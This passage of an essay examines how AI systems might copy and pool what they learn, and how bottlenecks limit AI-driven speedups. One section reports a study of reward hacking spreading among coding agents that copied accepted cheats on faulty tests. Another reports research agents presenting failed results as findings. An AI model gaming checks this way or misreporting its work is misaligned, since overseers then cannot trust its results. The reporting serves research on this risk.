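With a three-month lag, no single company can hold back the spread of an ability for long by charging too much or refusing customers, and governments have little time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous skill. Access was not the main obstacle for most firms. They could already pay for the best closed models, yet about two-thirds to three-quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau in the fall of 2026 that they were not using AI.

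## How AI systems could copy, pool and reuse what they learn

A cotton mill in Lowell had to pay to train every new weaver, and it lost the skill when the weaver left. An AI developer pays to train a model once and can then copy the weights to as many computers as it can afford to run. Each copy starts with everything the first one learned, so it needs chips and electricity but no training of its own.

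A developer can keep a model's weights, so it need not lose a skill the way the American weapons program lost the process for making Fogbank after experienced staff retired. A skill can still be lost when a developer replaces a model, because the new one may do worse at something the old one did well.

Copying a model spreads only what training has already put into its weights. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would find it worthwhile to train a model specially for one laboratory's slides and then again for its next small task. Ten thousand copies of a model would all lack experience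 with that laboratory's work. They would have to acquire it after deployment, as a new employee does, and then pass it on.

### Averaging what the copies learned

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital systems can pass on what they learn far more efficiently than brains can. What a person has learned depends on the particular neurons in their brain, so others can acquire it only by imitating what that person says and does, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

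Call the shared weights w, and let Δ₁ be the change that the first copy would make after studying its data, Δ₂ the change that the second would make, and so on up to N copies. Every copy then adopts

w(new) = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)/N

If a weight is 0.50 and three copies of a model would change it by +0.06, −0.01 and +0.04, the average change is +0.03 and all three copies move to 0.53. When each copy takes one small training step on an equal share of the data, averaging the changes gives the same result as training a single copy for one step on all the data. Developers already train large models roughly this way, dividing the data among thousands of chips. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

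In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information when they share what they have learned. Linguists estimate that speech in a wide range of languages conveys about 39 bits a second, so saying a trillion bits aloud would take about 800 years. But most of those bits are not separate lessons. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight groups of chips that exchanged results 500 times less often than usual, and the models performed just as well.

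Averaging also needs a common starting point. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. Averaging the two networks' weights produced a better network than either one if both had started with the same random weights, but a bad one if they had started with different weights, because two networks can store the same knowledge in different connections. The team used averaging from a shared starting point to develop federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a central computer.

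Federated learning works worse when the participants have very different experience. Yue Zhao and colleagues found in 2018 that accuracy could fall by about 55 percentage points when each device had examples of only one category. Giving every device the same small set of mixed examples recovered part of the loss. AI workers in a hospital, a law firm and a warehouse would have even less in common than those devices, so simply averaging their models would probably work badly, even though they would have the most to teach each other.

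### What 10,000 copies could learn in a day

If 10,000 copies of an AI worker each work eight hours a day, together they gain 80,000 hours of experience daily. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 40 working years, or the length of a human career.

Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of experience, gives a rough idea of what this would be worth. Ten thousand times the experience is about 13.3 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost of a piece of work by 20 percent, the cost falls by a factor of

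10,000^0.32 ≈ 19

This assumes that the copies share everything they learn and never handle the same case twice. If nine out of ten cases repeat one that another copy has already handled, the group has only 1,000 times as much distinct experience, and the cost falls about 9-fold.

| Copies | Working years of experience per day | Fall in cost if every case is new | Fall in cost if nine in ten cases are repeats |
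|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 10,000 | 40 | 19-fold | 9-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 85-fold | 41-fold |

Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed.

Pooling is more valuable for rare events. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in every 100,000 hours of work. A person has about a 55 percent chance of seeing it in a 40-year career. Ten thousand copies together have the same chance of seeing it in one working day. If the copy that meets it records the right lesson, the other 9,999 can be ready for it the next morning.

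A day's work by 10,000 copies still differs from 40 years of work by one person, who has about 10,000 working days and can use what they learn on one day to try a better method the next. Copies that pool their results every night can build on each other's work only once a day. They can test many ideas at the same time, but if each idea depends on how the last one turned out, adding copies helps much less. Some results also take months to arrive, however many copies there are.

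Many copies could make up for poor data efficiency. A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that a group of AI agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, but still learn it sooner because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. With 10,000 copies, the group would need a tenth of the time a person does. The reader adds that this would fail for learning to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Running a central bank has the same problem.

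### The employee who has read everything

Patel uses these advantages to argue that AI has spread slowly through firms mostly because it still lacks the necessary abilities. Firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. An AI worker of equal ability would be much easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up skills from other copies already working there. The firm could also start another copy of a worker it had already tested. Patel concludes that firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for such workers.

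In December 2025 Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was roughly 10,000 times below that level, and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers. The estimate exaggerates the gap, since Anthropic alone was earning about $10 billion a year by then, but a thousandfold gap would support the same argument.

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who compares advanced AI to skilled immigrants. Byrnes argues that experienced and enterprising people can move to a new country and start contributing to its economy immediately, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do whatever they do. *Foom & Doom 1*, by Byrnes, says that economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit AI into a process such as industrial design, while many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do that work. Byrnes expects the work to be unnecessary.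 Byrnes reasons that eight billion people have basically the same brain design and any of them who wants to do industrial design can just learn it, so copies of one AI design could too.

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever learn in that way. He expects a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does, probably in 5 to 25 years. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect chatbots or today's agents to fit into firms quickly.

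Skilled immigrants also take longer to settle in than Byrnes assumes. The economists Zvi Eckstein and Yoram Weiss studied people who moved from the former Soviet Union to Israel in the 1990s, many of them highly educated. Their foreign schooling and experience added nothing to their wages when they arrived, and employers took years to start paying for either. An AI worker could easily learn Hebrew, but it might wait much longer than an immigrant doctor for a medical license.

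An immigrant usually takes a job that already exists. A firm that used AI workers only to fill existing jobs would resemble the Connecticut mill that turned its old shafts with one electric motor. It could adopt the technology quickly and save money, but it would miss any gains from reorganizing the work. Still, a large supply of cheap, capable workers would be very valuable even in existing jobs.

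Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AI did not yet match human experts in everything, but said that slow diffusion was real too. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can start using it at once, but he said that start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does, because the large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. Its senior managers also have to decide that the tool is worth perhaps $50 million, explain the decision to their staff and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

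Both companies can buy the same product, so limits on what it can do cannot easily explain why one starts using it later. But the delay Amodei describes lasts months, not decades, and Patel accepted that diffusion might slow things slightly. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". He thinks the industry could take one to five years to earn trillions of dollars after AI matches the best human experts, though he doubts it will take five. Amodei has a commercial interest in predicting rapid growth, although Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years.

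In Patel's experience, models don't improve with coaching. He has asked them to pick the best clips from a transcript, and they do it about 70% as well as he would like. A human editor who starts at that level gets better over months by noticing what Patel and his audience enjoy. Amodei replied that a model can often read what a person would have to learn. A programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can take the code into its context, the text it can consider at one time. A context of a million tokens, or pieces of words, holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is in the code.

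Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied to an earlier version of Patel's argument in his newsletter, Interconnects, in 2025. He saw the problem as one of building better systems around the model. He knew of nobody who had put everything relevant to their job into a form that a model could easily read. All the writing in his newsletter would come to only about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the context of models available at the time. He expected better tools for managing such material in 2026 and, in 2027, models that seemed to adapt quickly without learning the way people do.

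Lambert and Amodei are most convincing about work that leaves a full written record. Reading faster is less useful for tacit knowledge. A model that had read everything the British laser laboratories wrote in 1971 might still have made the mistake of putting the capacitor on the bench. Firms can enlarge the record by keeping transcripts of meetings or asking experts to explain their decisions, but experts can only explain what they are aware of doing.

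### Continual learning in 2026

An AI worker that could learn from experience would depend less on what others had written down. The obvious method is to keep training the weights on each day's work, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly forgot how to add one. A network stores many skills in the same weights, and each training step changes those weights to reduce the error on the new examples, even if the error on the old ones rises.

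Developers can partly prevent this forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, changing the weights that matter most for old skills as little as possible, or leaving the original weights alone and training a small additional set. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, and by 71 percent when they trained only a small additional set. They also tried a model built to store facts in many separate memory slots. When they updated only the slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent. The models learned about as many new facts with each method. Even an 11 percent loss would be a serious problem if it happened every time a system learned something new.

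Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that each update to the weights also requires training equipment and a new round of performance and safety tests. Most agents therefore learn by writing down what they find out and reading it later, without changing their weights.

AI agents can save some of what they learn as programs. In 2023 researchers built Voyager, an agent that used the model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Whenever it managed something new, such as making a tool, it saved the program that had worked for later use. It found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents had. Another agent could load the same library of programs and do better with it. People share skills as software too, but an agent can save a skill as a program minutes after first using it, and thousands of other agents can load it at once.

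Tablan and colleagues tested written memory in AI agents doing simulated customer service for a bank. The agents tried each of 97 tasks four times, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, they wrote a short rule about what to do in that situation. With Mistral Large, a model that firms can run on their own computers, the success rate was 1.6 times as high as without memory when agents learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. It was 2.6 times as high when they also received the correct solution after a failure. With these corrections, the agents solved 22 of the 84 tasks that they never solved without memory. Corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

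The notes also helped when they were shared between models whose weights could not have been averaged. Mistral Large did 22.4 percentage points better with Claude's notes, and Claude did 6.6 points better with Mistral's.

These results show that agents can reuse a solution when the same request comes back. They are weaker evidence of general skill, because the agents repeated the same 97 tasks, and those that received corrections had already seen the right answer to each task they had failed. Even this kind of learning could be useful, since repeated requests make up much of customer service. All three researchers work for the company that sells the memory system.

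*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents can use their experience in new assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a computer chip's core design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes to the older version, checks its security and writes a warning for customers. The agents can keep notes, but their weights stay fixed. They must meet every item on a checklist to reach the next level, and those that fail twice go on to the next task.

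The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished 23.3 percent of the tasks. The share of levels passed counts some untried levels as failures, because an agent that fails the first level automatically fails the other four. Judging by these figures, the system passed about 286 of the 378 levels it reached, or 76 percent. The test also gives only indirect evidence about learning, because an agent with good notes can still fail a level that is too hard for it. Across 17 combinations of model and software, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though part of that gain may have come from the extra attempt alone.

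Written memory can also lose information, because agents often shorten their notes to make room in the context. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which shortening the notes lost 60 percent of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the agent was supposed to follow. They also cite evidence that a model can perform worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes include habits that suit only the model that wrote them.

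Patel expects AI companies to release early forms of continual learning soon, but thinks that matching human learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. In the 2026 experiments, agents benefited somewhat from experience, but did not yet show the steady improvement that Patel sees in his editors.

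### Private data and rival firms

Even if AI copies learned perfectly, they would often have no right to share what they learned. An AI consultant that has worked out one client's pricing may not pass it to the client's competitor. Patel describes a future in which agents send what they learn to a central "hive mind" model, which combines it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised business customers not to train on their data by default, and many customers would object if the companies did.

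Federated learning can reduce the problem, since the raw data stay where they are. In a 2021 study, 20 medical institutions used it to train a shared model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. By a standard measure of accuracy, the shared model did 16 percent better on average than models trained at a single institution. But the method does not guarantee privacy. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed that someone who sees the weight changes can sometimes reconstruct the images that produced them. Adding random noise makes this harder but can also make the model less accurate.

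Rival firms can cooperate in this way if they expect to gain. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies trained shared models on more than 2.6 billion of their laboratory measurements without showing each other the data. They reported that the models' predictions improved by a few percent, a modest gain for a project that took three years and required a legal agreement among all ten companies.

Large firms have a reason to keep their experience out of a common pool. In the table above, a firm with 100 copies has costs about 4.4 times those of a firm with 10,000. The small firm would gain a great deal from pooling, but the large one would lose most of its advantage. Competition between AI developers may weaken this effect. Patel points out that no developer has held a lasting lead, perhaps because staff change jobs, rumors spread and rivals work out how new products were made. He expects rivals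 to quickly imitate the first developer that makes progress on continual learning.

AI workers could share less than people do if what they learn for one customer is kept strictly separate from their work for others. New England's mills could not stop experienced weavers from taking their skill to another mill. A firm can delete an AI worker's notes at the end of a contract. Deleting them protects the firm's secrets but also erases general lessons that a human consultant would have taken to the next job.

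### When agents copy a bad habit

A shared record can spread mistakes as easily as good methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In most of the experiments, agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they could not complete. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone.

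Other agents worked in teams and could see the code their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record of them still showed agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated.

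Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater and several honest agents in each network. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Warnings from those agents kept it to 12 percent. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning and 2 when two did. Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted the cheat.

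Models responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, but the single OpenAI model used in most of the experiments copied readily. All the tasks involved programming, and honest agents had no way to pass, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary office work.

The bank experiment relied on the same kind of signal. Its agents saved a rule after learning whether an attempt had succeeded. This signal was reliable because a program compared the bank's final records with a correct answer worked out in advance. A real firm would often have to rely on imperfect checks, such as whether a customer complained. An agent that got around such a check could save the trick as a successful rule, and every copy that loaded the rule might repeat it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests hidden from the agents.

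In Vaid's experiments, cheating persisted within a conversation but mostly faded when a new agent took over. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents given a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All these agents had fixed weights, so each new session began without the habit. Continual learning could remove that protection, and Amodei has suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to keep them safe.

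## What faster learning would still have to wait for

In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of a COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, so designing the vaccine faster could have saved two days at most. AI systems that pool what they learn would likewise save little time wherever thinking takes up only a small part of the process.

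### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a share s of the time a process takes goes to steps that AI can speed up, and that AI makes those steps k times as fast. The other steps take as long as before, so

speedup = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, making a share s of a process k times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of less than 1/(1 − s), however large k is. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent, while peer review can add years.

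Now take a drug program that lasts ten years, with three years of analysis and seven years of trials.

| Change | Analysis (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Analysis 100 times faster | 0.03 | 7 | 7.03 | 1.4 |
| Trials take half as long | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.03 | 3.5 | 3.53 | 2.8 |

Halving the length of the trials saves more time than making the analysis 100 times faster. Faster analysis saves just under three years whether or not the trials are shortened, but if they are, that saving is nearly half of the total time.

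The formula treats analysis and trials as separate, but better analysis could also change the trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better analysis raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each drug took as long as before. More effective drugs could also be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, which could shorten its trial because finding patients is often a slow part of the process.

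### Weak links

Across a whole economy, people can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. A hospital that is short of nurses can buy monitors to track patients' heart rates, but it still needs nurses to change bandages. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one kind of work can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, meaning that a shortage of it limits total output however plentiful the others become. The usual example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986.

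Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines could do an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share s of the economy, while the amount of all other work stayed the same. Output would grow by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in the bottleneck formula. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that the mental work someone could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third.

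| σ | Gain from unlimited software (%) | Gain from unlimited mental work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 238 |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3, which gives a surprisingly small gain from unlimited mental work. The gain is small partly because their calculation assumes that people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If those people and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and be just as useful there, the gain at the same σ would be about 78 percent. The true gain is probably between the two, since an accountant can retrain as an electrician but not quickly.

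The history of computing suggests that weak links do limit productivity. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, Tonetti's coauthor, as saying that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. People's productivity has not risen by nearly as much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

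Weak links do not rule out rapid growth, because machines can do more and more tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when each one was automated. They calculate that, in American private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, since halving its rate of automation cuts the 3.6-point minimum to 0.1.

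Jones and Tonetti then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by summer 2026 the fastest scenario reached 13 percent growth by 2040, but considers this still too slow and expects at least 30 percent. Most of that disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, which historical data cannot settle.

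### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research. This is the economist whose patent data measured the burden of knowledge. About two-thirds of research spending pays for people, and the rest pays for equipment, buildings and materials. With a σ of 0.5 and a fixed budget, the model gives these results:

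- Progress becomes 2.25 times as fast if machines become infinitely good at everything they already do.
- It becomes only 1.44 times as fast if AI can do just half of that work, because laboratories still need things like centrifuges and telescopes.
- It becomes 4 times as fast if infinitely good machines do all the work machines do now and also take over a quarter of researchers' own tasks.
- It becomes 225 times as fast if they take over 90 percent of researchers' tasks.

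The jump from 4 to 225 explains why people can agree on the model and still expect very different futures. Benjamin Jones thinks superintelligence could greatly speed up pure mathematics or software design, because nearly all of the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly. These initial speedups would fade if later discoveries were harder to make.

### A test of AI researchers

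All these calculations assume that AI becomes very good at the tasks it takes over. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but many research questions can't be checked this way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two of these questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

The questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables is given data that no longer resemble its earlier data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents'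 papers from 1 to 6, as they would for the conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix.

Their judgment was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. An AI reviewer available to the agents never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. They finished with more than half of their model budget unused, so a shortage of computing power does not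 explain the result.

Two papers make a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But some faults did not depend on taste, such as both papers exceeding the conference's nine-page limit. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. More capable models came out later in 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

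*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) reports somewhat better results. Two AI reviewers read five papers written by agents. One considered all five good enough for a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference, and the other was often undecided. Both gave higher marks for correctness than for novelty. AI reviews are weaker evidence than reviews by human experts, but they show a similar pattern of sound execution and modest ideas.

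If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents, and this gap might close quickly. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer could do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Chess and driving

Even a researcher with excellent judgment needs facts that nobody has collected yet. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two cases in which machines had to collect their own data. In one, DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. As it improved, it produced better games to learn from, and within hours it played better than any person.

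Self-driving cars learn through a similar loop. Better software can handle more realistic roads, driving on those roads produces more useful data, and the data improve the software. This process took more than two decades. Unlike a lost game of chess, a car's mistake can kill someone, so developers could make each round of testing only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever mistakes are costly and developers cannot easily simulate the work. They see a firmer limit on learning about people. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works may require trying it on people. They think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

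By late 2026 the slow loop had produced a working taxi service. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was operating in 14 American cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa order a ride, where it had started service earlier that year (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It also added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

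Waymo is still a small part of how people travel. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record of about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, or 51,000 a day in a state of 39 million people. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

The first safe version took a very long time, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but what happened afterwards counts against them. They expect many learning loops to repeat separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organization. Waymo's software evidently did not have to start again in each city, since software that can already merge in Phoenix has much less to learn in Tampa.

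### Learning more from less

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that a teenager can learn to drive with a few months of occasional practice, and that some drive tolerably well after 10 to 20 hours. They conclude that self-driving software took so long because it was data-inefficient, meaning that it improved little per unit of experience. They see no reason why future AI should stay less data-efficient than people, or stop at the human level. They apply the same argument to knowledge about society. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a more efficient learner could perhaps find out a great deal from them without running experiments.

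By the first driving lesson, though, a teenager has spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and how people behave. Teenagers also crash much more often than experienced drivers, a risk that the public accepts from them but might not accept from a company.

Data efficiency also does little to shorten the time it takes to prove a system safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A car that learned everything in twenty hours would still have to drive those miles, though a larger fleet would finish them sooner. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would need about 12.5 years and 2,500 cars about six months. Adding patients would not similarly shorten a drug trial that has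 to follow each of them for five years.

In their published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another way around slow learning, which is to do most of it where practice is easy to get. Cotra suggests that after 10 million attempts at various video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. This depends on how well skills transfer from one setting to another. Testing its software on billions of simulated miles helped Waymo, but it still needed years on public roads.

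Transfer can fail without anyone noticing. One clue in the data used to test Epic's sepsis tool was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That clue made the predictions look good, but it comes too late to help in a hospital, because a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection.

Narayanan told Cotra that any of three things would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development: a practical skill that developers had created almost entirely in a laboratory, skills from games that carried over strongly to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations. He also suggested testing whether a model could become fluent in an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook alone.

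Waymo's cars learned partly on real roads, so their driving is not a laboratory skill of this kind. Programming agents are a closer example, but software is unusually easy to practice on because a computer can run it and report errors. Cotra also pointed out that outsiders can rarely measure transfer, because AI companies do not disclose everything their models trained on.

### Amodei's limits and Drexler's workflow

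Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how much greater intelligence helps with different tasks, and how soon. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase that Benjamin Jones borrows, and listed five things that limit it:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals, for example, take a certain time to grow.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of ideas but few accelerators powerful enough to test them.
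- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and their unwillingness to come to harm.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI down a lot at first, and then less as AI finds ways around them. It might design a test on cells that gives the same information as an animal experiment. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By the bottleneck formula, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the steps that AI cannot shorten take less than a tenth of the time the whole process takes now. In the drug program above, trials take seven-tenths of the time, so Amodei's forecast requires AI to shorten trials as well as analysis.

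Kapoor and colleagues cite this forecast as an example of the belief that superintelligence will easily overcome bottlenecks. That is a little unfair, since the essay lists those bottlenecks. The disagreement is about how quickly AI could find ways around them, and the essay gives plausible examples but little evidence about speed.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, addresses the same problem in his AI Prospects essay *The Platform*. The essay divides the work of putting an idea into practice into five stages and describes how AI could eventually speed up each one.

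| Stage | How AI could speed it up |
|---|---|
| Design | Helping people clarify vague aims and proposing alternatives |
| Development | Building and testing prototypes faster |
| Production | Running robots and designing specialized machines |
| Deployment | Handling transport, assembly and setup, and explaining products to their users |
| Adaptation | Watching how a product performs and collecting complaints |

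The production stage illustrates Drexler's point. A specialized machine can assemble more than 300 million copies of a product a year, or about ten a second, but it is complicated to design and can make nothing else. If AI made such machines cheap to design, manufacturers could use them for many more products. Faster design would also help to build factories, since they are products too.

Speeding up every stage can save more time than speeding up most of them by a larger factor. Suppose each of the five stages takes two years. If AI makes four of them ten times as fast and leaves the fifth unchanged, the total falls from 10 years to 2.8. If it makes all five four times as fast, the total falls to 2.5 years.

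Drexler describes what AI could do at each stage but does not estimate how long any stage would take. The workflow also leaves out getting people to agree. Grocers and manufacturers spent the 1960s arguing over a product code, and they were held up by that disagreement rather than by design or manufacturing.

### Which delays AI could shorten

The remaining delays fall roughly into four groups, and AI could affect each of them differently.

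| Kind of delay | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Growing a crop or building a power station | Cut the number of attempts and the idle time between steps |
| Experimental | Finding out whether a drug helps patients live longer | Choose better candidates and find earlier signs of success |
| Legal | Getting approval for a new drug or crop | Prepare and review the paperwork faster |
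| Chosen | Refusing to try a risky policy on the public | Give people better information for their decision |

AI cannot make corn ripen in a week, but people have often found ways around physical delays. Seed companies grow extra generations in warmer places during the winter. AI might find more such methods, or predict the results of a cross well enough that breeders need fewer generations. Building power stations and chip factories is harder to speed up. Better planning could prevent mistakes and keep crews busy, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set.

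Shortening experiments would probably save the most time. Doctors can sometimes judge a drug by an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, instead of waiting to see who survives. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. AI could look for more reliable signs, but researchers would have to confirm each sign in long trials before using it to shorten later trials.

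Legal delays come partly from paperwork and partly from decisions about what the law should require. When a company wants approval for a genetically modified crop, AI could help it assemble the evidence and help officials read it. But if the law requires three seasons of field trials, only legislators or regulators can reduce that to two. Faster paperwork could also bring in more applications, and the queue would then grow unless officials worked faster too.

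COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could run steps in parallel that they normally do one after another. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Neither advantage required cleverer scientists, and a trial of a vaccine for a rare disease would have taken much longer to record enough infections.

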